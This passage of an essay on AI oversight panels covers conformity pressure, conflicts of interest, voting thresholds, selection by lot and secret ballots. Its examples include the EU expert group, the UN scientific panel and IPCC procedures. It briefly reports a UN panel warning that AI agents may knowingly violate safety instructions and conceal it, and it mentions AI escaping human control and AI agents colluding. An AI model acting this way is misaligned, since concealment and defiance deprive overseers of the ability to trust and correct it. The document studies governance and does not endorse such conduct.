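In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People judging alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. In each group, all but one of the students were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student, who answered last or nearly last, went along with them 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of the 123 students tested this way never gave in.

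When one other person in the room gave the right answer, students made only about a quarter as many errors as when they faced the majority alone. Errors still fell to 9% when the other dissenter gave a worse answer than the majority did. In another version, the ally joined the majority after several rounds, and the student's errors rose almost to the level seen without an ally. A bloc that wins over one of two objectors therefore gains more than one vote.

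In *The Power of Social Influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people in Switzerland, using five actors in each group. Participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, close to Asch's result. Paying them for correct answers reduced this to 25%. Participants also conformed to the group's answers on political statements 38% of the time. Judging political statements is closer to a panel's work, because they have no obviously correct answer.

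Asch's line-judging experiments with strangers show that a unanimous group can make people say things they don't believe, even when nobody threatens them and nothing important depends on the answer. The experiments can't show how often this happens on expert panels, whose members have reputations to protect and more reason to trust their own judgement, but also have to keep working with the people they contradict. In 1980 Perrin and Spencer tested British students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry, who went along with the group in only one of 396 trials. They later tested young men on probation, with probation officers acting as the majority, and the young men conformed about as often as Asch's subjects. Technical training may help people resist group pressure, though perhaps not when the group has power over them.

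Experts may also have good reason to follow a majority. If six competent colleagues disagree with Member 4 about the same test results, she should wonder whether she has missed something. Asch interviewed students who had conformed and found that some had decided the others must be right, while others knew the answer was wrong but didn't want to stand out. Only the second group fits the definition of silencing, and a member's vote alone doesn't show which group she belongs to.

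### How "red lines" left the EU's ethics guidelines

In 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among its 52 members, or 26 if lobbying associations are included. Four members were ethics experts, and ten came from consumer protection and civil rights organisations.

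The group asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed a list that included autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Metzinger recalls in *Ethics washing made in Europe* that the group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, gently asked whether they could take out the word "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives and other members who wanted a more positive text then insisted on removing "red lines" too. The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, refer to "concerns" and "tensions" instead.

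Metzinger had made the same complaint before publication. In slides for an event at the European Parliament on 19 March, Metzinger (2019) wrote that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry dominated the guidelines. Ursula Pachl, who represented a European consumer organisation in the group, supports part of his account. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had pushed for the deletion. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment, but his account is weaker evidence because he had helped Metzinger write text that the group didn't use.

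These accounts come from the side that lost, and no industry member seems to have answered them in detail. Industry held half the seats, too few to win a majority vote alone but far more than it needed to block text in a group seeking agreement. Any group of 52 people would have struggled to agree on strong wording, but this looks like more than ordinary dilution because the group had asked for red lines and then removed the term itself.

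Pressure came from academics as well as industry, according to Klöver and Fanta. Metzinger and others had also written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of human control, and two academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, reportedly threatened to withdraw if it stayed. The article doesn't quote either of them on this. They may well have believed that speculation about conscious machines would discredit the guidelines, and an honest member can refuse to sign a text she thinks is wrong. But the reported threat also meant that other members risked losing two colleagues if they kept their honest opinion in the text. The group reduced the section to a footnote, which says that some members took such risks seriously and that "many others consider this unrealistic".

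Readers could at least learn from the footnote that members disagreed. The guidelines contain no similar note about red lines, so readers had to learn of that dispute from Metzinger. He called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but still the best of their kind in the world, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* records.

Some of the red lines returned in later documents. In June 2019 the same group recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals, in a document that Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans certain kinds of social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition. The members who opposed red lines in the guidelines evidently did not gain lasting control of the group or of EU policy.

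### The UN scientific panel's first report

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreements. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). A week later, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticized the report for presenting "a smoothed broad consensus". Dignum, who reportedly threatened to leave the EU group, had also served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

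Tucker and colleagues quote the report as saying that "no member endorses every point". The published disclaimer is milder, stating that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". It adds that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous".

The report does describe disagreement among researchers. Forecasts of AI's economic effects range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. The report cites one study that found a 15% relative fall in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, and another that found almost no effect in Denmark. A chapter on gaps lists questions on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, including how much AI helps people make biological weapons.

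But it never attributes a disagreement to the panel's own members. Readers can't tell whether all 40 members accept the warning that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" or whether ten tried to remove it. The criticism is therefore correct about disagreement within the panel, though it is too broad as a claim about the science.

Members' public remarks suggest that they had differences to report. On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reported that on the same day Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing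 in fear is not that helpful". The two statements are compatible but differ in emphasis. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that experts still disagree about what one can extrapolate from the evidence.

None of this shows that anyone silenced a member, and no member has said so. Haste is a simpler explanation. The panel first met in March and produced the report in three months, in time for a conference of governments in Geneva on 6 July. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Settling on wording that 40 people can tolerate takes less time than recording who disagrees and why. The report names the three people who helped with drafting and states that they answered to the panel on substance, but it doesn't explain how members settled disputes over the text. The next annual report is due for a similar conference in May 2027, according to the Independent International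 Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, so the panel will have much more time to record disagreements.

### Summaries that governments approve line by line

Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter the UN panel's text, as they can at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The UN panel says it "exercised full discretion" over the report's content. If that is accurate, its members faced weaker formal pressure than IPCC scientists do.

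IPCC scientists write long reports, each with a short Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line, usually over several days, and must agree on every line. The scientists attend and can reject wording that conflicts with the full report. Delegates can't rewrite the full report, but they can remove an accurate sentence from the summary, which is the part most officials read.

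In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had led the chapter on international cooperation, published a letter describing how delegates approved his section of the summary only after the scientists removed everything that made any government uncomfortable, almost 75% of the text. The chapter itself was not changed. Long sessions also wear down small delegations. The session on the 2023 synthesis report overran by about two days, and some delegates from developing countries had to leave before it ended.

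In return, the IPCC gets a summary that governments find hard to disown because they have approved it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a fragile balance between governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence. An AI panel that only summarised research might accept that bargain. It would be dangerous for a panel deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, because the government most likely to delete a finding would be the one whose companies built the model.

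AI panels could copy one protection from the IPCC's procedures. If delegates can't agree on a report, those who disagree can ask to have their views recorded. The IPCC also publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts and the authors' answers, so outsiders can trace many changes made before the approval session.

### Resigning in protest

A member whom the others keep overruling can resign and explain why. The public then learns that something is wrong, but the panel loses an honest member, and whoever controls appointments gets a seat to fill.

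Suppose Member 7 expects five more reviews before his term ends and has a 10% chance of casting the decisive vote in each. If the right result is worth 10, as before, staying is worth 5 × 0.1 × 10 = 5 to him. He should resign only if he thinks the warning sent by his resignation is worth more than that. If the company has begun to ignore the panel, his future votes are worth almost nothing, so he loses little by resigning.

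The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police cameras, was in roughly that position. In June 2022, after a school shooting in Texas, the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier report in *How to design an AI ethics board* that Axon had not consulted the board first and that nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon put the project on hold at the same time, and its chief executive regretted that members had left before he could answer their questions. The resignations may have helped stop a dangerous product, but they in effect ended the board and left a weaker body to review later products. According to Schuett and colleagues, the advisory council that Axon set up later that year had a narrower task, commenting on some of its products from the standpoint of ethics and racial equity.

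Meta's Oversight Board faced a similar choice in 2025. In January, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful content without consulting the Board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that in February a coalition of more than 250 groups and advocates called for a mass resignation, arguing that it would show the public that the Board had no real power. The co-chairs answered that they would examine the changes through their cases and issue binding decisions.

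The Board didn't resign as a body. In April it criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and called on the company to assess their effects on human rights, but Meta kept the main changes. By staying, the members kept their power over individual posts and put their criticism on the record, but they also let Meta go on pointing to an independent board.

Two cases can't show which choice works better, and Axon faced public outrage as well as resignations. But the cases suggest that leaving has more effect when most members leave together over one specific decision. A single departure is easier to explain away, and it leaves the remaining objectors more isolated, much as Asch's students were when their ally joined the majority.

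A threat to resign can achieve more than a resignation, because the panel still has time to respond. In 1986 the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission investigating the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, threatened to take his name off the report unless it included his own account of the shuttle's reliability. The commission printed his account as an appendix. But few members are famous enough for such a threat to matter, so a panel that relies on it leaves the rest unprotected.

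### Giving every member what Feynman had to demand

A right to publish a minority opinion would let any member do what Feynman did with his appendix, without having to make a threat. The right raises *e* in the dissent condition because people the member respects will read her reasons even if she loses the vote. With the earlier numbers, once *e* exceeds 2, Member 4 speaks regardless of what her colleagues do. The right has to include time to write, perhaps ten days after the majority settles its text, or a late majority draft will leave members no time to use it. Meta's Oversight Board already describes minority views in its decisions without naming the members who hold them.

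Before discussion, each member would submit a provisional view and reasons in writing to the secretariat, which would announce only the totals. This would stop a bloc from persuading each objector that she is alone. In the earlier example, Member 4 stayed silent because she gave each of the other three supporters of delay only a 40% chance of holding firm. If she learned that four members favoured delay in their written views, she might raise that estimate to 90%. Her chance of being decisive would then be 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the left side of the condition would rise from 1.6 to 8.3, above the expected punishment of 2.

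In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found that people conformed much less when they had first written down and signed their own judgements of line lengths. In the late 2000s the US Food and Drug Administration switched its expert committees from sequential to simultaneous voting because it worried that early votes influenced later ones. But people also become attached to mistakes they have written down, so panels should expect members to revise their views and should ask them what changed their minds.

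Rotating the chair and the drafter would keep one bloc from controlling every agenda and first draft. Rotation wouldn't help in a review where a member of the bloc is the drafter, so the panel should also announce the order of votes and circulate texts several days ahead. Pairing drafters from opposing sides, as the EU group did with Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, protects each text. Pairing is slower, though, and two stubborn drafters can stop the work.

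Tucker and colleagues ask the UN panel to publish summaries of its meetings and explain how it handles minority positions. A panel could go further and record why it deleted a finding and who asked for the deletion. Such a record would have settled much of the argument over the EU's red lines. Members might respond by bargaining in private. Limiting the record to deleted findings and weakened conclusions, rather than logging every edit, would keep it short, and a member who saw a finding disappear without an entry could complain of a specific breach.

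### Whether published dissent weakens a panel

A company that loses a 6–1 decision will quote the dissenter in interviews. It may also try to seat a member whose job is to dissent, since an industry fighting regulation often needs only to make the science look unsettled. In a survey experiment, Aklin and Urpelainen found that even modest disagreement among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy (*Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy*, 2014). Public dissent could similarly weaken a panel's authority when the panel most needs it, such as when it is trying to delay a popular product.

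But a panel that hides a disagreement can't be sure it will stay hidden. Metzinger's criticism of the EU guidelines appeared within a day of their release, in a newspaper, where the other members could not print a reply beside it. Compromise also did not ensure that the Commission followed the group's advice. In 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. Feynman's appendix to the *Challenger* report, by contrast, became one of its best-known parts without discrediting the rest.

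A unanimous vote is also more informative when members are free to dissent. If a panel never publishes dissent, a 7–0 approval may mean that all seven members were convinced or that four of them gave up objecting, so a careful reader has to discount it.

Manufactured doubt is still a danger, but a panel can reduce it by setting rules for how members dissent. A minority opinion should identify the finding it disputes and the evidence against it, and the majority should be able to print its answer on the same page. The summary should also include the number of members on each side, so that one objector doesn't look like half the panel. A planted dissenter could still meet these conditions, but only by making an argument that other experts can check.

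## Who may sit on a panel, how many votes decide, and selection by lot

Rules on membership and voting determine how much a company must pay to capture a panel. At the flat price of 10 a vote used earlier, a company that needs four of the seven votes pays 40 if no member already leans its way, but only 10 if three do. Requiring five votes adds 10 to each total. It also means that two members who refuse every offer, rather than three, are enough to make bribes for decisive votes expensive, because the company then needs all five of the others.

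### Financial ties, waiting periods and recusal

The most common membership rule bans financial ties to the companies under review. Regulation 2025/454 (European Commission, 2025), which sets up a scientific panel under the EU's AI Act, states that the experts should be independent from any AI provider. "Provider" covers public authorities that develop AI systems as well as companies.

A waiting period extends the ban to people with recent ties. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a confidential panel for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. When a paper claims that a model is safe, the panel would check supporting evidence that companies can't publish. Academics could join only if they had received no funding from a frontier AI lab in the past 24 months. The rule doesn't cover jobs that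 members take after their terms end.

Staff of outside evaluators such as METR could also join if no single frontier developer supplies most of their organisation's funding. An organisation that got 45% of its money from each of two developers would qualify, even though it would struggle to operate if it lost either one.

Recusal excludes members only from the cases in which they have a conflict of interest. Under the NeurIPS proposal, a member would withdraw if she had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, or if a close relative worked for the organisation submitting the paper. Because the panel would not know who wrote the papers, the institution storing the evidence, which would know, would presumably have to check for conflicts. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators withdraw if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company under evaluation.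 The rule does not cover shares in a rival company, although an evaluator who held them might gain from a delay.

Recusal works only when a panel judges one company at a time. A member of the UN's scientific panel who works for Google could step aside from a brief about OpenAI, but not from every passage of a yearly report that affects Google.

Neutral rules can also change the result. In the seven-member panel, Member 5's firm sells services to the company and Member 6 used to work there. A strict ban on financial ties to the company would remove both, leaving a 3–2 majority for approval, which is enough unless the rules require four votes in favour. Member 1 would stay, because hoping for a favour from the ministry is not a financial tie to the company. A panel can limit such unintended effects by fixing the number of votes it needs and choosing substitutes before it knows which cases it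 will hear.

### Caps, reserved seats and rotation

A cap prevents one employer or country from filling a panel. The UN General Assembly (2025) allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation on its scientific panel, and no UN employees. But the limit on affiliation applies to each company separately, so several companies can still act together. The Council on Foreign Relations counted four of the 40 members with primary posts at big American technology firms. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names two members from such firms, Joelle Barral, who is French and works for Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who is Ethiopian and works for Microsoft. Neither counts toward the limit of two Americans.

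Four of 40 members can't win a vote on their own, but they could help block a finding if the panel needed near-agreement. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reported co-chair Maria Ressa as saying that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. If that meant agreement from nine in ten of the panel's own members, five objectors could keep a finding out.

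Some panels also reserve seats for particular groups or aim for a balance among them. The UN panel has 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions. Regional balance makes it harder for one region to dominate, but a government may expect the expert from its country to speak for it. Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, yet Particle's *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reports that Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against the list, and the Inquirer quotes its complaint about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

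A rule against company ties would not have addressed Ukraine's concern. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had recommended an expert committee that excluded anyone who worked for a government or a private company, or earned significant consulting fees from either, though former employees could still have served.

Rotation is meant to stop members from growing too close to each other or to the companies. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, look to human institutions for ways to stop AI agents from colluding. They note that regulators who deal with industry insiders for years can adopt the industry's outlook without realising it, so agencies often rotate their staff. They add that collusion is easier in small groups whose members meet repeatedly and can watch each other,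 which describes most review panels.

But rotation needs a supply of replacements. With only 20 qualified experts, a seven-member panel could change completely only once before it had to recall former members. Terms that all end together create a different problem. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists all 40 terms on the UN panel as running from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, so whoever controls the next selection will control every seat.

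### Three panels compared

The EU panel has the most direct role in regulation. Its tasks include advising on which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's call for candidates (2025). The Commission announced on 1 June 2026 that it had recruited 60 experts (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

| | UN scientific panel | EU scientific panel | Proposed NeurIPS panel |
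|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Yearly reports on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Advice to the EU's AI Office and national authorities | Checking confidential evidence behind safety claims in papers |
| Members | 40, for three years | 60 | 5 to 7, for three years |
| Selection | The General Assembly appoints a list from the Secretary-General after an open call | The Commission selects after an open call | From academics, national AI safety institutes and outside evaluators |
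| Ties to AI companies | Allowed, but members must disclose them | Members must be independent of AI providers | No lab funding for academics in the past 24 months |
| Other limits | At most two members per nationality or affiliation, and no UN staff | Members may not take instructions from anyone | Recusal for recent co-authors, among others |
| Declarations of interest | Required, but the first report included none | Public | In writing, repeated for each paper |
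| Voting rule | None in the founding resolution | The panel and its secretariat must agree on one | None in the proposal |

According to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the EU panel adopts its rules of procedure by simple majority, but only on a proposal from its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. The rules may allow a silence procedure, in which a proposal usually passes unless someone objects before a deadline. A frightened member who would otherwise abstain then helps the proposal pass by staying silent. Whether this favours the company under review depends on the proposal, since silence would help a proposal to classify its model as a systemic risk just as much as a proposal not to classify it.

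### The dispute over interests on the UN panel

Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The report came four days after the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

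The UN's *FAQ* on the panel states that members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, and that they serve in a personal capacity. It adds that the UN secretariat supports the panel but does not direct its scientific work, and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves its findings. Diplomats tightened the disclosure rule while drafting the panel's terms. The UN's June 2025 draft only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests, but the July draft required it.

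Disclosure to the UN doesn't let the public judge how serious a conflict is. Tucker and colleagues raised this in July. The panel's first report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and it included no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture.

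The UN's acknowledgement isn't evidence of capture either, since disclosure rules exist to reveal conflicts. In the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. That warning doesn't look like a favour to OpenAI, but it doesn't rule out capture, because a donor with money in a rival, or with strong views about the dangers of AI, might welcome it. Publishing members' declarations, as the EU does, would let outsiders check which members had ties to whom.

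Even a baseless allegation can damage a panel's work. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for study panels of the world's science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report however competent the panel is.

### A warning about the EU panel

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, thinks disclosing conflicts of interest is not enough. The AI Act requires the AI Office to "actively manage" potential conflicts on the scientific panel. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission, argues that this is impossible because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It cites David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who holds that conflicts must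 be eliminated, not managed. The letter says any experts with conflicts should join the Act's separate advisory forum instead. In November, ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) repeated that the panel should avoid even the appearance of a conflict.

The letter also warns that AI companies could successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel is not objectively impartial, and cites a March 2024 judgment in a pharmaceuticals case. A company that knew of a member's conflict of interest could therefore use it to challenge a decision that went against the company, even if that member had voted against it too. So even a panel that trusts its members has a practical reason to prefer strict rules.

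ICCL is less convincing when it suggests that strict rules would be easy to meet. It expects the Commission to have little trouble finding impartial experts, since the Commission and EU governments fund the best academics in their fields. But it also quotes an American antitrust official who said it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert".

### Drawing seven members from 60 experts

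A lot takes the choice of members away from the company and the ministry. The Gujarat researchers used one to assign auditors to plants. Suppose 60 qualified experts are willing to serve on an AI panel, 20 of them would follow a coalition, and an official draws seven names at random. The chance that exactly *k* of the seven are followers is

C(20, *k*) × C(40, 7 − *k*) / C(60, 7)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. There are about 386 million possible panels. For *k* = 4 the formula gives 4,845 × 9,880 / 386,206,920, or 12.4%. Adding the chances of five, six and seven followers brings the total to 16%, so the coalition would hold a majority in about one draw in six.

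The next table shows how this changes with the number of votes needed for approval, assuming the followers vote together and get no help from anyone else.

| Votes needed to approve | Chance that the coalition can force approval | Seats needed to block approval | Chance that the coalition can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3 | 43% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 2 | 75% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 1 | 95% |

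The make-up of the pool matters as much as the draw. If a ban on financial ties removed ten of the 20 followers and nobody else, the coalition's chance of getting four seats would fall from 16% to 2.3%. But if the coalition centred on the ministry, and the ban instead removed 20 honest experts who had worked in industry, the pool would have 20 followers among 40 people and the coalition's chance would rise to 50%. A ban therefore helps only if it removes followers at a higher rate than everyone else. Even without a ban, the chance would rise to 50% if half of the 40 honest experts declined to serve and all the followers accepted.

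A coalition that appoints the seven members needs only four friendly experts. If the members are drawn at random from the 60 experts, it would need 57 friendly ones to be certain of four seats. The coalition can still bribe or threaten the members once their names are known, so the panel should begin work soon after the draw.

The draw also needs protection. If the ministry could cancel one result it disliked and draw again, the coalition's chance of a majority would rise from 16% to 29%. Holding the draw in public, and drawing substitutes at the same time, would make a redraw harder to arrange.

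A panel can combine selection by lot with reserved seats by drawing members from a separate list for each group. If all of the coalition's 20 followers work in industry and industry gets two of the seven seats, the coalition can't get the three seats it needs to block approval under a five-vote rule. Separate lists give much less protection if the followers are spread across all of them.

### Which mistake should be harder to cause

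Requiring five votes instead of four makes it harder for the coalition to force a dangerous release, but lets it block a safe model in 43% of draws. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how bad each error is.

The figures allow a rough comparison if we assume the coalition is as likely to want a wrongful delay as a wrongful release. Requiring five votes instead of four lowers the chance of a forced release by about 12 percentage points and raises the chance of a forced delay by about 27. This change is worthwhile if a wrongful release does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a wrongful delay. Requiring six votes instead of five lowers the chance of a forced release by only three points and raises the chance of a forced delay by 32, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful release does more than ten times as much harm.

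For models that could do severe harm, it should be harder to cause a wrongful release than a wrongful delay. The panel can end a delay at its next meeting, but no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The developer, which wants approval, also usually has the most to gain from influencing the panel.

Wrongful delays can still do harm, for example by keeping a useful medical tool from patients. A blocking minority can also use its votes to help a developer's rival or to demand favours. If review is voluntary, a developer that expects to be blocked may choose not to take part.

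Sending a blocked model to a newly drawn panel after, say, a month could limit the damage. The coalition would have to get three seats twice, which happens in only about 18% of cases. But the company would also get a second chance, raising the likelihood of a forced approval under the five-vote rule from 3.6% to 7%.

A panel that only publishes findings has less reason to set a high threshold for warnings. If the report says how many experts took each side, readers can discount a warning that most of them reject, but they can't weigh one that the panel left out. A panel that requires broad consensus guards against false alarms but misses some real dangers.

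The default also determines which side needs the votes. Morse and colleagues proposed that a council of 40 governments review the UN panel's yearly report. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 governments, agreed to change it. A single government can hold up a sentence in the climate panel's summaries, but under the Oxford proposal it could only add a dissenting footnote.

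### When independent experts are scarce or think alike

Few people can test an advanced model, and Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that this group partly overlaps with the labs. Strict independence rules would shrink it further. Industry also funds much of AI research, so a ban that covered every industry grant could exclude many academics.

The experts who remain may also share one outlook. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found many evaluators and company employees share professional and social networks and have similar ideas about AI's risks. A ban on company money doesn't change those ties or ideas. It could even narrow the panel if most of the remaining candidates came from a few nonprofits with the same donors. Drawing seven members by lot doesn't help either if everyone in the pool has the same outlook.

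Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to measure political or ideological conflicts. A quota for opinions would require somebody to classify each candidate's views, and candidates would have a reason to claim to hold whichever view was in short supply.

#### Industry advisers without votes

Under the NeurIPS proposal, industry researchers could serve as non-voting consultants when no voting member had the necessary expertise, and the panel would record their advice in its public statement. Morse and colleagues proposed an industry advisory council that would meet the UN's experts at least three times a year. They also proposed allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20 people. Working groups would approve reports by a two-thirds vote, so even in a group of 15, blocking a report would take six members.

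An adviser without a vote can still influence a panel's decision. If she is the only person present who understands a test, the voting members may have to accept her account of what it shows. Having two advisers from competing companies would be safer because each would have a reason to correct the other, though both might play down a danger that their companies share.

#### Mixed disciplines

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to have skills in risk analysis, experiments and interviewing, and knowledge of the places where people use the system. For some systems, they would add members of the affected community. A doctor or a security engineer may ask questions that someone trained in an AI lab would not think of.

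But members who can't follow the technical evidence tend to defer to those who can. If only two of the seven members understand it, and the other five vote with them whenever the two agree, a coalition that wins over those two gets all seven votes. So mixing disciplines could make capture easier on technical questions. The panel needs several technical experts who do not depend on each other, and enough time for them to explain the evidence to the other members.

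Skill tests could widen the pool of panel candidates by letting capable reviewers qualify without having worked at an AI company. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators prove their ability in independent tests, some hidden among their ordinary cases so that they don't know which cases are tests. Nobody currently runs such a scheme for AI evaluators.

#### Parallel panels

A second panel can check the first. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan for disputed findings, the fund administrator would choose the second reviewers. Vishwarupe and colleagues would spread confidential reviews among several institutions. The conference would assign each paper, so authors couldn't look for the most lenient reviewers, and its own panel would check a sample of results for differences in strictness.

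Two panels could also judge the same model separately. Suppose each draws seven members from its own pool of 60 with 20 followers, and the model needs four votes on both panels. The coalition can then force approval in 2.5% of cases and block it in 29%. Both figures are lower than for one panel with a five-vote rule, but two panels take twice as many people. A single panel of 14 that needed eight votes would let the coalition force approval in 3.5% of draws and block it in 12%, so on these numbers one large panel is the better use of 14 experts.

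Parallel panels also prevent a bloc that controls the discussion on one panel from isolating an objector on the other, and a disagreement between the panels shows readers that the evidence is unclear. These benefits depend on the panels staying separate and having members from different backgrounds. Two panels from the same few laboratories would probably overlook the same danger, and the public could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. An organiser could draw one panel from AI researchers and the other from fields such as computer security and medicine, but the second panel might still need technical advisers from the companies under review.

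## Whether votes and names should be public

A panel has to decide who may learn how each member voted. If it publishes the votes, newspapers can ask a member why he approved a model that later did harm, but AI companies can also use the list to decide which members never to hire again. If the votes stay secret, companies can't single out members for their votes, but nobody outside the panel can notice that a member always votes the way a government ministry wants.

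### Names, interests, votes and reasons

A panel can open or close four kinds of information separately.

| What the panel publishes | What the public can do with it | What a coalition can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Members' names | Check their expertise and see who is missing | Approach members before the vote |
| Their interests | Spot conflicts | Learn which employers or funders could put pressure on them |
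| Their individual votes | Hold each member to account and look for patterns | Reward or punish each vote |
| The panel's reasons | Check whether the finding follows from the tests | Sometimes guess who wrote a passage |

Existing bodies publish some of this information and withhold or delay the rest. Meta's Oversight Board publishes its members' names and the reasons for its decisions, but not who held a minority view. The US Federal Reserve publishes its rate-setters' names and votes soon after each meeting, and the transcripts about five years later.

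Publishing members' interests usually harms honest members least. The company already knows that Member 5's firm sells it services, so only the public learns something new. The public has reason to want this information, since Sandström and Hällsten found in 2008 that applicants for research grants did better when someone on the evaluating panel shared their affiliation. But members should declare only ties that bear on the panel's work. If Member 4 had to disclose the size of her mortgage, a coalition could work out how badly she needs her next contract, while the public would learn nothing about her judgement.

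A standing panel can hardly hide its members' names from the company, because members visit its offices and question its staff. Hiding names makes more sense for people who judge single cases from documents, such as referees of research papers. Publishing the panel's reasons is fairly safe, although an unsigned passage on biological weapons will identify its author if the panel has only one biologist. Whether to publish individual votes is the hardest question, because a coalition wants to see those most.

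### A secret ballot in a panel of seven

In Dal Bó's model, hiding both the votes and the count raises the price of bribing seven members from 0.7 to slightly more than 40. On a small panel, though, outsiders can often work out a secret vote. Members 1, 2 and 3 are sure to approve the model, so if the panel delays it, the company can deduce that the other four all voted for delay.

The ballot still protects Member 4, because the company can make this deduction only when her side wins. Let *d* again be the chance that Members 5, 6 and 7 all hold out. With the earlier numbers, voting for delay is worth 1 + 10*d* to her, and the expected punishment is 2*d* instead of 2. She does better by voting honestly whatever she expects of the others, so the four no longer all stay silent because each expects the others to give in.

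Harsher punishment can undo this. If the punishment were ten times as severe, the expected loss would be 20*d*. She would then vote for delay only if she thought the others had less than a 10% chance of holding out, in which case her dissent would be unlikely to matter.

The protection also requires the panel to announce only its decision. If it published a count of 4–3 for approval, the company could work out that three of the four exposed members had voted against. Members must also be unable to prove how they voted. If Member 4 could photograph her ballot, the company could ask for the photograph and treat a refusal as an admission that she had voted against approval. Member 1 can still report what she said in the meeting, but not how she voted.

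### The judicial trilemma

International courts have tried several combinations of these rules. In 2017 the law professor Jeffrey Dunoff and the political scientist Mark Pollack argued that a court can fully have at most two of three things:

- **independence**, the judges' freedom to decide on the facts and the law
- **accountability**, which on these courts mainly means that governments can decline to reappoint a judge
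- **transparency**, which here means that outsiders can see how each judge decided

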